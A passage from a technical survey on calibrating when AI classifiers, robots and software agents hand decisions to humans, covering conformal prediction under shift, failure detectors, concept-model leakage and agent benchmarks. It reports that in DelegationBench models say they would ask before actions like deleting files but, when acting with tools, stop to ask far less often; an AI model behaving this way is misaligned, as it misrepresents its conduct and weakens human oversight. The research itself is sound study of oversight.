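The method assumes that the inputs change but their meaning does not, which *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) writes for concepts as $P_{\text{new}}(c\mid x)=P_{\text{old}}(c\mid x)$. It also assumes that the old data include some cases like the new ones. If the classifier can separate old from new images perfectly, the weights become infinite, and no old cases can be reweighted to represent the new ones. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the usual test for changed meanings also fails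 without overlap, because it compares old and new labels for the same input. They instead define the change through optimal transport, which matches the two datasets at the lowest total transport cost, and estimate the size of the shift from samples.

The adjustment is simpler if only the frequency of a concept changes. Suppose streaks appear in 25% of images at a general clinic and 50% at a specialist one, but look the same at both. The odds of streaks are three times as high at the specialist clinic, so the system multiplies the odds of each estimate by three, which turns 40% into 67%. Class-conditional conformal sets need no adjustment if they use the original scores.

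### Adjusting the error level after each outcome

Gibbs and Candès proposed a method in 2021 that makes no assumption about how the data change. After each case, the system learns the true value and adjusts the error level $\alpha_t$ it uses for the next set:

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t),$$

where $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 if the set missed the true value and 0 otherwise. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.1 and a step size $\gamma$ of 0.01, each miss lowers the level by 0.009, which widens later sets, and each success raises it by 0.001. Starting from 0.1, twelve misses in a row push the level below zero. Every set then contains all values, and the system asks a human about every case.

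For any sequence of cases, the share of misses after $T$ cases differs from the target by at most

$$\frac{\max(\alpha_1,\,1-\alpha_1)+\gamma}{\gamma T}.$$

Here the bound is 9.1 percentage points after 1,000 cases and 0.9 after 10,000. A larger step size tightens the bound but makes the sets less stable. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because a system could meet it without using the image, by returning both values nine times and an empty set the tenth time.

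The main obstacle in a handover system is getting feedback. A robot that judges whether a door is open may learn the answer seconds later, but a biopsy result can take weeks. The human's answers to the system's questions are not enough either, because the system mostly asks when a set contains both values, and such a set always includes the correct one. If the system updated only on those answers, it would keep recording successes, raise its error level and ask less and less, without detecting its mistakes on single-valued sets.

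To avoid this, a person can check a random 10% of the single-valued sets, and the system can count each miss they find as ten misses. The step size then has to be smaller, because a single miss found in these checks changes the error level a lot.

### Separate calibration for each site

If the operator knows which site each case comes from, calibrating each site separately is often the best choice. This requires exchangeability only within each site, and no likelihood ratios. In the day and night example, calibrating on the ten night images alone would put the threshold at their highest score and give the prediction sets about 91% coverage at night, compared with 82% under weighting.

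This requires labelled data from every site. The spread of results for small calibration samples, described earlier, shows how much data is needed. The table assumes a target of 90%.

| Labelled cases from the new site | Set coverage that 95% of such samples reach or exceed |
|---|---|
| 9 | 72% |
| 49 | 82% |
| 99 | 85% |
| 499 | 88% |
| 999 | 88% |

About 100 cases per concept are therefore enough for a first threshold, and going beyond 500 adds little benefit. For class-conditional sets, these numbers apply to each value of the concept. If streaks appear in 10% of images, it takes about 1,000 images to get 99 with streaks.

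### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A separate detector can check whether an input resembles the training data at all. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance between the image's internal features $z$ and their average $\mu$ over the training images, which takes account of how the features usually vary together:

$$D(x)^2=(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu).$$

To choose a threshold, the developer ranks the new image's distance among those of $n$ ordinary images that played no part in training:

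$$p=\frac{1+\#\{i:D_i\ge D(x)\}}{n+1}.$$

If the system raises an alarm whenever $p\le0.05$, then on average at most 5% of ordinary images cause a false alarm. This threshold does not guarantee that the system will catch any particular share of unfamiliar images.

Whether a check can detect unusual inputs depends on which features it uses. Skirzyński and colleagues found that the internal vectors of a concept embedding model contained the shape of the unfamiliar robot feet, which a simple classifier trained on those same robots could recover 99% of the time. The front-end model could make little use of this information, but a distance computed on the vectors might reveal that the robot is unusual. A check on the final concept estimates would miss the blue jay with the yellow crown, because the estimates describe an ordinary blue jay.

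A system can still be correct on an unfamiliar input. The prototype model by Zhang, Barry and Brandao rejected more than half of the ordinary bird photographs, so an operator who sent every rejected image to a human would gain little from automation.

*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) trains a second model, called an audit model, to provide the uncertainty signal. In one of its examples, a classifier was optimal on the old data, but in the new data the labels are partly random in part of the input space. Retraining the classifier cannot remove that randomness, but an audit model can learn where the classifier has become unreliable.

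### Adapting the concept layer

Instead of adjusting the trigger, developers can adapt the model. Choi, Raghuram and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Concept Bottleneck for Foundation Models Under Distribution Shifts*, which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025, do this without any labels from the new setting. Their method, CONDA, works on models that score concepts from the features of a large pretrained network such as CLIP. Two other classifiers built on the same features each predict a label for every new image, and CONDA takes the more confident prediction as a pseudo-label, a stand-in for the true one. It then adapts the model in three steps:

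1. It adjusts the concept detector so that the concept scores for each class resemble those in the original data. The loss is $\log(D_{\text{own}}/D_{\text{other}})$, where $D_{\text{own}}$ is the image's Mahalanobis distance to the class of its pseudo-label and $D_{\text{other}}$ is the average distance to the other classes.
2. It retrains the front-end model on the pseudo-labels.
3. It adds a few new concepts to make up for gaps in the original list.

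The table shows average accuracy on the changed data for five of the 15 combinations of dataset and concept list that Choi and colleagues tested.

| Change | Concept list | Better of the two pseudo-labelling classifiers | Before CONDA | After CONDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on a different background (Waterbirds) | general-purpose | 61.1% | 32.0% | 60.7% |
| Animals in different surroundings (Metashift) | general-purpose | 94.7% | 84.5% | 93.7% |
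| Tissue images from other hospitals (Camelyon17) | general-purpose | 93.7% | 89.7% | 91.2% |
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10) | general-purpose | 84.1% | 82.6% | 84.4% |
| Corrupted small photographs (CIFAR-10) | learned from data | 84.1% | 89.8% | 85.1% |

The gain on Waterbirds is large, but the model had reached 98% before the background changed. CONDA raised accuracy in 12 of the 15 combinations, and in each of these the concept-based model had started out less accurate than the better pseudo-labelling classifier. In the other three, the model had started out more accurate, and CONDA lowered its accuracy by 1.5 to 4.6 points. CONDA therefore seems to move a model's accuracy towards that of its pseudo-labels, whether that is higher or lower. An operator should compare the concept-based model with both pseudo-labelling classifiers on a small labelled sample before switching CONDA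 on.

The best step also depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, adjusting the concept detector alone worked better than using all three steps together. For changed backgrounds, retraining the front-end model alone worked about as well as using all three, or better.

Choi and colleagues measured the accuracy of labels but not of concepts, so their results do not show whether a handover trigger remains valid. CONDA changes the detector without checking that the "streaks" concept still detects streaks, so any earlier calibration of the concepts no longer applies. The concepts it adds also start without names. Choi and colleagues caption them automatically, but a human cannot answer a question about a concept if the caption leaves its meaning unclear. After adapting a model this way, developers need to recalibrate it with concept labels from people.

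### A procedure for operators

No single signal covers every shift, so an operator has to watch several.

| Change | Does concept uncertainty rise? | Signal to watch |
|---|---|---|
| Noise or blur | yes in a concept embedding model, no in DCBM | average entropy, or each concept's score compared with its usual range |
| Hidden evidence for one concept | hardly, in a concept embedding model | human checks of what is visible |
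| Missing concept value | probably not | sum of the probabilities of values that exclude each other, distance of internal features |
| Broken correlation | often not | human checks of confident estimates |
| Changed dynamics | unknown | gap between expected and actual movement |

Random human checks are the only signal here that does not depend on the model. Checking just 20 of the cases that the system decided alone can often reveal a large rise in its error rate. Four or more errors would appear in fewer than 2% of such samples if the true error rate is 5%, but in about 89% if it has risen to 30%.

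When average entropy rises and the checks find a few more errors than usual, mostly on estimates of moderate confidence, a reasonable first response is to widen the sets, for example by lowering the error level from 0.1 to 0.05. In the earlier example, the system asked about "streaks" when the estimate was between 38% and 62%. A lower error level might extend this range to 20–80%. That would catch an error at 75% but not one at 99%, so widening does little against a broken correlation, which can cause errors at high confidence.

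The operator should stop relying on the trigger and send every case to a human if any of the following happens:

- a check of 20 automated decisions finds four or more errors;
- several of the wrong concept estimates were above 95% or below 5%;
- a classifier can separate the new inputs from the calibration data almost perfectly, and no labelled cases from the new setting exist yet.

While people decide every case, they also produce the labels for recalibration if they record the concepts as well as the final decision. They should record the concepts before seeing the model's estimates, which might influence them. After about 100 labelled cases per important concept, the developer can compute a new threshold and test it on further cases. If the system would have decided 59 of these further cases alone and made no mistakes, the developer can be 95% confident that its error rate on such cases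 is below 5%. If it made one mistake, the developer needs 93 such cases to reach the same conclusion.

If the detector was confident when it made the errors, a new threshold will not be enough. A threshold high enough to catch them would make the system ask about nearly everything, and a lower one would let it repeat the same mistakes. The labelled cases are then more useful for retraining the detector, after which the developer needs about 100 new ones to calibrate it.

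## Timing the handover in an agent that acts over many steps

The thresholds described so far apply to one case at a time. In an agent that acts over many steps, one error can lead to another, because each action changes the next input. A trigger that runs at every step also has many chances to raise a false alarm. When it alerts a person, that person needs time to respond, and the agent keeps acting in the meantime.

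### Calibrating over whole episodes

Suppose a trigger raises a false alarm at 1% of steps, and an episode lasts 200 steps. If the false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx 87\%.$$

In episodes of 200 steps, the trigger could raise a false alarm at only about 1 in 3,900 steps if false alarms are to occur in no more than 5% of episodes. Monitoring five concepts instead of one increases the chances for a false alarm from 200 to 1,000 per episode.

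Consecutive steps resemble each other, so false alarms tend to cluster. *When Jev Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes an agent in a simulated household that had to examine an alarm clock under a desk lamp. The agent finished in three steps on its own, but when a check was added on whether to pick up an object, it reached the right desk and never took the clock. All 14 checks came out as "pick up nothing", once by only 54% to 46%, and the task failed at the limit of 50 steps. That narrow margin was a good reason to call a human, who could have ended the loop immediately.

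Developers can allow for such clusters by calibrating on whole episodes. For each of 99 successful episodes, they record the highest uncertainty score that any concept reached at any step. They use the 95th smallest of these 99 values as the threshold. A new successful episode from the same source then has at most a 5% chance of crossing it. This is split conformal prediction with episodes in place of images, and the 5% limit holds however closely the steps within an episode are related. The drawback is that the 19,800 steps in these episodes provide only 99 calibration cases.

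### Questions about the next step of a plan

*Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses episode-level calibration to limit wrong actions instead of false alarms. Its method, KnowNo, is for robots that use a language model to plan. For example, a robot might be told to put "the bowl" in the microwave when a metal bowl and a plastic one are on the counter.

1. The language model writes four possible next steps, and the system adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here".
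2. Each option gets a letter, and the model's probability for that letter becomes the option's score.
3. Every option whose score reaches a conformal threshold goes into the prediction set.
4. If the set contains one option, the robot carries it out. If it contains several, a human chooses among them.

For plans with several steps, Ren and colleagues score the whole plan by its weakest step:

$$s(\text{plan})=\min_t\; p_t(\text{correct option}).$$

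A plan's score is the lowest score among its correct options, so a three-step plan whose correct options score 0.90, 0.35 and 0.80 scores 0.35. If calibration on many plans gives a threshold of 0.25, the robot considers the set of all options that score at least 0.25 at each step. Every set contains the correct option exactly when the plan's score reaches the threshold, so one calibration covers the whole plan. If developers instead calibrated each step separately at 90% and the misses were independent, all the sets in a ten-step plan would contain the correct option only 35% of the time.

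Ren and colleagues used 400 calibration scenarios and a stricter threshold to be 99% sure of achieving the promised success rate despite random variation in the sample. For a target of 85%, this means calibrating at about 89%. They reported that their method needed 10–24% less human help than the methods they compared it with. The guarantee assumes that the human always chooses correctly and that new scenarios resemble the calibration scenarios. It covers only the choice of plan, so the robot may still fail while carrying it out.

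A robot can also meet the guarantee while asking a poor question. *Introspective Planning* (Liang, Zhang and Fisac, 2024) gives the example of a user who asks for a soda. If the robot's set contains Coke, Sprite and an apple, the set counts as correct because it includes the drink the user wanted. The paper therefore measures how often a robot asks about a clear instruction, how often it acts on a single option that is wrong, and how often it asks when it should but offers unsuitable options. The second rate corresponds to the error rate among single-valued sets.

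Their own method aims to make the scores more accurate before calibration. It retrieves the three most similar tasks from a collection of 400, each with a written explanation of which options were valid. The language model then writes the same kind of explanation for the new task before it scores the options. In the microwave example, explaining that metal is unsafe leaves only the plastic bowl, so the robot does not need to ask. Liang and colleagues report fewer unnecessary questions under the same kind of guarantee.

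KnowNo's options are actions, but a robot can also be uncertain about a concept that determines the action, such as what a person intends. In *Risk-Calibrated Human-Robot Interaction via Set-Valued Intent Prediction*, Lidard, Pham and colleagues (2024) had a robot sort objects after seeing a few examples from a person. The bins were for vegetables, toys and miscellaneous orange objects, so a carrot could belong in two of them. The robot collects every intent whose probability reaches a threshold and works out the best action for each. It asks only if the actions differ. For example, "vegetables" and "produce" are different intents that lead to the same bin, so the robot doesn't need to ask which one the person means.

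Lidard and colleagues choose the threshold by testing many settings on recorded interactions and keeping those for which the data rule out an excessive risk over the whole interaction. A user can limit several risks at once, such as how often the robot fails and how often it asks questions. The method reduced human help by 5–30% compared with other approaches. Asking about intent can also reduce later questions. Once the person has told the robot that they are sorting by colour, it can place the next orange object without asking, provided the intent has not changed.

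### Alarms from a robot's internal states

A planner can choose the right bowl but cannot detect that the gripper has missed it, so developers add failure detectors to vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *SAFE* (2025) reports that these models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks but only 30–60% of attempts at new ones.

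SAFE trains a small network on the model's hidden states, the internal numbers from which it computes its movements. The network gives each step a failure score. Developers only have to label each training run as a success or a failure. In one version, the score adds up over time, so it rises even when everything is going well, and the threshold has to rise with it:

$$\delta_t=\mu_t+h_t .$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score at step $t$, and $h_t$ is a margin. Functional conformal prediction, which works on whole curves instead of single scores, sets the margin so that at most a share $\alpha$ of new successful runs ever cross the threshold. This limits false alarms but not missed failures.

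The table shows how often a failed run had a higher failure score than a successful one, averaged over four combinations of model and simulated benchmark. Guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Familiar tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE, simple network | 81% | 78% |
| SAFE, network with memory | 82% | 77% |
| Distance to the nearest stored hidden states | 81% | 74% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 80% | 67% |

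SAFE scores only slightly lower on new tasks, whereas the Mahalanobis distance scores 13 points lower, presumably because a new task looks unusual even when the robot succeeds at it. The robot's own output probabilities were a poor signal. For the two models that provide them, the best measure based on these probabilities scored 62% on new tasks, while SAFE's simple network scored 77%.

A detector can separate failed runs from successful ones and still raise alarms at the wrong time. If a robot drops a pot at step 150 of 200, SAFE is trained to treat the 149 good steps before the drop as failures too. Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) show in *FailureSpot* that this can make alarms come too early or too late. They had people mark the onset of failure, the first step at which the robot no longer makes meaningful progress. To reduce the labelling, they first trained the detector on warning signs in the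 planned movements, such as freezing, sudden large motions and plans that contradict the previous ones. People then labelled only the runs the detector was most uncertain about. This improved detection for whole runs and single steps on three robot models.

Even a perfectly timed onset alarm may leave a person no time to act. If the gripper misses a glass and slowly pushes it towards the edge of the table, a person has a few seconds to intervene, but a glass that slips from the gripper is already falling when the alarm sounds. Developers should measure lead time from the alarm to the last moment when a person could still prevent the damage.

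Accurate detectors can also be slow. *VLA-FAIL* (Seligmann, Gospodinov and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on real robots. In a task with cups, a detector that sampled many possible plans had the best combined precision and recall for one of the robot models, at 0.98 out of 1. But it had the worst score, 0.42, on a measure that also counts detection time, where lower is better. A simpler detector, which compares each plan with the previous one, scored 0.97 and 0.28 on the same two measures. The simpler detector averages its score over time to suppress false alarms, giving each new value a weight of 10%. A sudden jump therefore takes about seven updates to reach half its size, which leaves the human less time to respond.

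Seligmann and colleagues kept their thresholds constant over time because their episodes varied greatly in length. Step 100 may be the end of one episode and the middle of another, so a threshold set for that step would be hard to interpret.

Distribution shift is a bigger problem. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, changed lighting, new objects and reworded instructions. Their modified version, also called SAFECAST, adds runs with distracting objects and rephrased instructions to both the training and calibration data. The table gives F1 scores, which combine the share of alarms that are correct with the share of failures detected (higher is better).

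| Robot model and setting | Every run declared a failure | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

On the real robot with π0, both detectors had lower F1 scores than a rule that declares every run a failure. The detectors might still save work, because that rule would leave no automation and F1 doesn't count successful runs correctly left alone. The scores are also averages over thresholds from strict to lenient, so one well-chosen threshold could do better. But good results in simulation were no evidence that the alarm would work on this robot. Operators still need labelled runs from the new setting, because the added runs only approximate its conditions.

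### Whether an alarm needs a named concept

These detectors work without named concepts, so they need only one label per run, which is much easier to collect than a label for every concept at every step. Hidden states can also contain information missing from the concept list, as with the unfamiliar feet of the cartoon robots, so an alarm based on them can react to problems that nobody thought to name.

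But such an alarm leaves the human to work out what is wrong, and the pilot study by Peng and colleagues suggests that people are bad at finding the faulty concept just by watching. A question such as "Is the bowl on the left made of metal?" directs a person to the relevant part of the scene, and they can answer it without knowing how to steer the robot. The question has to name the right concept, however. If the robot asks about the bowl while its gripper is slipping, the question draws attention away from the problem.

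Developers can combine the two approaches by using the hidden states to decide when to call a person and the concepts to decide what to ask. If the alarm goes off and a relevant concept is uncertain, the system asks about that concept. If every concept appears certain, the system may be confidently wrong about a concept, or the cause may be something the list of concepts doesn't cover, so a person should take control. To measure how much naming a concept helps, developers could give operators the same alarms with and without the name and compare how quickly they recover the robot.

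### Language-model agents that answer fixed questions

Software agents have recently gained something similar to a concept layer, called a typed decision model. It takes a description of the situation, a question and a list of permitted answers, and returns a probability for each answer without writing any text. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) traces its parts to older methods, including classification with language models and selective prediction. Current interest in these models began when TypeSafe released Jev, a commercial model, on 15 September 2026.

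*GLiDE* (2026) gives the example of an agent deciding what to do about a parcel that arrived damaged. The model ideally returns 64% for a refund, 21% for a replacement, 11% for escalating the case and 4% for requesting more information. An agent that always takes the most likely answer would issue the refund. An agent that hands over whenever its confidence is below 90% would call a human, even though escalation has a probability of only 11%. An agent therefore needs a confidence threshold even when handover is one of its possible answers. Some systems add an intermediate step. *ThinkJev* (2026), for example, has the model reason at length about uncertain decisions before answering, which could reduce the number of questions a person has to answer.

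Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers that appeared within nine days of Jev's release. They report that deciding whether to act is much harder for these models than choosing among actions. In one test, the model's wrong tool calls averaged 78% confidence, so a 75% threshold would probably have let many of them through.

The usual way of choosing a threshold, picking one that reaches the target accuracy on a calibration sample, is also unreliable. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (Brom and Weigang, 2026), the accuracy guarantee failed in 147 of 190 evaluations with this method, because a threshold can reach the target on one sample by luck. With Learn then Test, which requires statistical evidence for each threshold, the guarantee held in all 190. But even this method sometimes failed on newly collected data, and a threshold calibrated for Jev in English met a 95% accuracy guarantee in only 8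 of 51 other language versions. Ordinary typing mistakes were enough to make guarantees calibrated on clean text fail.

A guarantee for each decision gives only a weaker guarantee for the whole episode. If an agent makes 20 independent decisions at 95% accuracy, it gets all of them right only 36% of the time. Errors can also get through when the checks on an agent are incomplete. *Think Before You Act* (2026) describes a system that checks an agent's proposed actions against fixed questions derived from company policy. Of 101 incorrect actions in its development data, 42 passed every question, because the questions covered the policy but not the user's request. Better-calibrated answers would not have caught those errors.

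### Whether agents ask at the right moment

Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, measured how the value of an answer depends on when the agent receives it. They removed a piece of information from the instructions and supplied it after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the expected number of actions. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of short tasks with software tools.

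| Missing information | From the start | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of the task | 80% | 78% | 50% | 44% | 39% | 39% | 40% |
| Which data to use | 57% | 46% | 36% | 36% | 32% | 25% | 33% |

Learning the goal early was almost as good as knowing it from the start, but learning it after 70% of the task no longer helped. The paper's results do not support, as a general rule, the stronger claim in its abstract that answers after the midpoint do more harm than never asking. On a set of programming tasks, agents that got an answer about the goal 90% of the way through still succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 46% without one.

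In another 300 sessions, the models could decide when to ask. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Asking around the halfway point is late for a question about the goal, judging by the MCP-Atlas results. However, these sessions used simulated office tasks, where the timing of an answer about the goal made no clear difference, so the delay may have done little harm there.

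Newer models still have this problem. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), which tests agents that operate a computer for different users, only GPT-6 Astra (23%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (12%) asked for clarification in more than 5% of information tasks. Across all models, only 24% of the questions were about something the user had left out, and 53% about something the user had already stated.

Agents also stop to ask a human less often while doing a task than they say they would. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) showed ten models a proposed action, such as permanently deleting a file, and asked whether to proceed. It then had the models carry out the same tasks with tools. Every model stopped to ask less often when acting, and for one the rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. A test that only asks a model what it would do can therefore greatly overestimate how often it calls a human. But three of the models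 followed explicit written rules almost perfectly, with a balanced accuracy of at least 97%. Developers should give the agent written rules for when it must ask, or put the trigger in separate software, instead of relying on the agent's judgment.

Agents can also give up too soon. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) gave coding agents a tool for handing over to a human, which greatly reduced pointless work after they had found the evidence they needed. But some agents also handed over when a temporary fault would have cleared after two failed attempts. One model's success rate on such faults fell from 70% to 64%. If retrying is safe, the trigger should allow a few retries before handover.

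### Comparing response time with the time left

When an alarm goes off, the agent has to know whether it can keep going while it waits for an answer. That depends on four times:

- $D$, the time until harm becomes unavoidable if the agent carries on;
- $R$, the time until the human answers;
- $A$, the time the agent needs to act on the answer;
- $F$, the time the agent needs to reach a safe state by itself.

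The agent may carry on while it waits only if

$$R+A<D .$$

For $R$, developers should use a slow response time, such as the time within which 95% of answers arrive, because an average would be too short about half the time. If the condition fails, the agent should slow down or move to a safe state immediately. If the condition holds but no answer comes, the agent must start moving to a safe state after at most $D-F$. If $F$ is longer than $D$, the alarm came too late, and the developer needs an earlier warning or a slower robot.

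Suppose a robot moves at 0.5 metres per second towards an object it may have misidentified. It has 3 metres left before a collision becomes unavoidable, so $D$ is 6 seconds. The person answers within 8 seconds in 95% of cases, and steering around the object takes 1 second, so the total of 9 seconds is too long. If the robot halves its speed, $D$ grows to 12 seconds and it can keep moving while it waits. If stopping takes 1 second, the robot must begin to brake if it has no answer after 11 seconds.

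The available time varies between tasks. *Action Windows Are Inherently Temporal* (2026) tests robots in simulated tasks where an action is possible only for a limited period, from 11 seconds for withdrawing cash to 30 seconds for entering a code. A person who takes 13 seconds to answer would be too late for the cash withdrawal but could be in time for the code. Developers therefore need to measure $D$ for each task, and $R$ with the people who will be on call.

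Steering a robot remotely requires much faster reactions than answering a question. In *The Effects of Communication Delay on Human Performance and Neurocognitive Responses* (2025), people who controlled a mobile robot became slower and less accurate once the delay rose from 200 to 300 milliseconds. *CARE* (2026), which tested a robot that moves loads with a human operator, found that delays of up to 2 seconds caused more stalls and lost tracking, while overall success changed less. Over a slow connection, it is therefore better for the robot to steer and ask a person about a concept.

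### What the agent should do while it waits

Standing still is not always safe. *HABIT* (2026), a dataset for teaching robots to work near people, at first had the robot pause when a person approached. The trained robot frequently collided with people, so it was then taught to retreat instead. A robot holding a hot pan should put it down before waiting, and an automated car should not stop in the middle of a junction.

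A safe state also takes time to reach. *Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) uses the outcome of each step to adjust how cautiously a robot plans. Its guarantee accounts for the possibility that even the most cautious plan may need $K$ steps to take effect. If the robot starts at its safe setting, its average loss after $t$ steps can exceed the target by up to $K/t$. With $K=20$, that is 10 percentage points after 200 steps, so the guarantee offers little protection in a short episode. Developers still have to plan a safe stop for each situation.

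While it waits for a human's answer, a software agent can often keep working on parts of the task that do not depend on it, as long as it can undo that work. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, analyse several agents that share one human. In their model, an agent with other work left may do better to ask early, because the person can answer while it works. The agent can also keep searching for the missing information and withdraw the question if it succeeds.

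How long to search depends on the chance that the answer is there to be found. Let $p$ be the probability that the records contain it and $a$ the chance that one search finds it if they do. After $k$ failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

$$\frac{p\,a\,(1-a)^k}{1-p+p\,(1-a)^k}.$$

With $p=0.6$ and $a=0.5$, this probability is 30% for the first search, 21% for the second and 14% for the third, so it soon becomes more attractive to ask. In simulations, Wang and colleagues' method for coordinating the agents reduced total cost by 18–31% on average compared with three common rules for when to ask. The method assumes that the human's answers are correct and that the developer knows these probabilities.

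If nobody answers, the agent should stay in its safe state and call someone else. If it acted on its own estimate after a time limit, it would be treating a busy person's silence as agreement. When an answer arrives, the agent should check that the situation is still the same, because a door that was open when the person looked may have closed since.

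## Making the human's answer improve the decision

Even if a person answers the right question correctly and in time, the decision can still be wrong because the model does not use the answer as intended. People can also answer wrongly, hesitate, or accept an estimate they should have corrected.

### What leaks past a concept

Suppose that when streaks are present, a detector rates them at about 0.81 in melanomas and about 0.87 in harmless moles. Both numbers mean "probably present", but a front-end model can learn to use the difference to tell the two apart. When a dermatologist confirms the streaks, both numbers become 1 and the model can no longer use that difference.

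Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, defines this task leakage as

$$I(\hat C_i;Y)>I(C_i;Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. The model's version of the concept, $\hat C_i$, reveals more about the label $Y$ than the true concept $C_i$ does.

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) uses a simpler measure, the accuracy a model achieves beyond what the true concepts allow. If perfect concepts would allow 80% and the model reaches 88%, at least 8 points come from leakage. A model with poor detectors can leak and still stay below 80%, so a surplus of zero doesn't rule out leakage. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a stricter test, in which the model is retrained after the concept labels are shuffled among the images. A model that relies only on the concepts'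 meaning should then do no better than guessing. A label-free model, which learns its concepts from CLIP's scores, failed this test badly.

Some leakage is useful. If the concept list for an animal classifier lacks "scales", the model needs other information to recognise reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the model stays accurate and still improves when people correct its concepts, and recommends training the model to do well once every concept is correct.

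Verghese and colleagues found that this is not enough when people correct only some concepts. They trained models with a residual path on 80 different lists of 50 bird concepts, then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders. With the recommended training, a full set of corrections slightly reduced the average loss. But in 91% of the orders, the loss at some point along the way was higher than with no corrections at all. The researchers then added a penalty for every correction that makes things worse:

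$$\max(0,\ \text{loss after one more correction}-\text{loss before it}).$$

The penalty lowered the share of harmful orders to 51% and the worst average increase in loss from 0.0054 to 0.0004, while species accuracy stayed at 78%. The average increases were small even without the penalty, but an average can hide individual birds that the model misclassified because of a correction.

### Leakage poisoning

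Letting image information bypass the concepts causes more trouble when the images change. A concept embedding model (CEM) computes two vectors from the image for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". Correcting a concept selects one of these vectors but does not change its contents. If noise corrupts the image, it also corrupts the vectors, and the damage remains even after a person corrects every concept. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this leakage poisoning.

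On CIFAR-10, correcting every concept brought a CEM to 91% accuracy on clean photographs but only 75% on noisy ones. A standard concept bottleneck model ends at the same accuracy on both, because each correction replaces an estimate with a fixed number and a full set of corrections leaves nothing of the noisy image. (The "soft" robot controller in the tag experiment also had a path around its concepts, though its failure had other possible causes.)

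Their remedy, MixCEM, splits each vector into a fixed part and a residual that depends on the image:

$$c_i^{+}=\bar c_i^{+}+\big(1-H(p_i)\big)\,r_i^{+}(x),$$

with a matching formula for "absent". The fixed part $\bar c_i^{+}$ is the same for every image, $r_i^{+}(x)$ is the residual, and $H(p_i)$ is the entropy of the detector's estimate in bits. At an estimate of 99% the residual keeps 92% of its strength, at 80% it keeps 28%, and at 60% only 3%. Noise tends to push the estimates towards 50%, which closes the path. After a correction, the residual's strength still depends on the detector's original uncertainty, so the person's certainty does not reopen the path.

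This is why the researchers calibrate the concept estimates with the Platt scaling described earlier. During training, they randomly delete residuals to make the front-end model less dependent on them. They also add a loss term that rewards the model for predicting the right label from only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

The largest gain came on photographs of 50 kinds of animal, with only a tenth of the usual 85 concepts. On images with random specks of noise, the CEM and MixCEM were both about 17% accurate before anyone corrected their concepts. A full set of corrections raised MixCEM's accuracy to 84%. The paper gives MixCEM's lead over the CEM as "up to approx. 48%" without naming the unit. If that lead refers to the fully corrected models, the CEM would have ended at about 36% if the unit is percentage points, or about 57% if it is a relative gain.

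MixCEM has limits that matter for a handover:

- With every concept corrected, it reached 98% on clean animal photographs, so the noise still cost 14 points.
- If the image is so damaged that an expert cannot recognise a concept, nobody can correct it, and some of the poisoning may remain.
- The residual shrinks only if uncertainty rises. A detector that is sure it sees wings because the background is blue lets the residual through almost in full.

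The researchers acknowledge the first two. Their test with birds on unfamiliar backgrounds is fairly encouraging on the third. When the concept list was incomplete and every concept was corrected, MixCEM scored more than 10 points higher than a CEM variant designed to respond well to corrections.

### Concepts that a machine has labelled

Machine labels save annotation work, but they can make human answers harmful. Skirzyński and colleagues trained two models on the same 12 concepts for their cartoon robots: a standard model that learned from the true concept labels, and a label-free model that learned from labels from CLIP. They then corrected both models' concepts with the true values.

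| Concepts corrected per robot | Accuracy, true labels in training | Accuracy, CLIP labels in training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.6% | 71.9% |
| Up to one | 83.5% | 60.8% |
| Up to three | 84.5% | 57.3% |
| All | 85.7% | 53.6% |

CLIP's scores for "pointy feet" might not match what a person means by the term. To test whether this explained the drop in accuracy, the researchers repeated the corrections with the model's own answers, rounded to "present" or "absent". No concept changed from present to absent or back, so a difference in meaning could not matter. Accuracy on the robots that received corrections still fell by 11.3 points, compared with 14.7 points for the true answers. The front-end model must therefore have depended on the exact scores, which is leakage.

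Part of the drop may instead come from how the label-free model applies corrections. A correction sets the score to an extreme value, the 5th or 95th percentile of the training scores, and the front-end model's training data may rarely have contained several extreme values together. Whatever the cause, even confirming a correct estimate can make the decision worse.

The same test shows a hidden loss in models with good concept labels. A CEM trained on the true labels lost 18.0 points when it received its own rounded answers and gained 9.3 when it received the true ones. The true answers first had to offset the loss from removing the leaked information.

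Real images gave similar results. The models in the second row learned from CLIP's labels.

| Concepts from | Skin lesions, before | Skin lesions, all corrected | Birds, before | Birds, all corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 69.0% | 83.8% | 39.6% | 70.6% |
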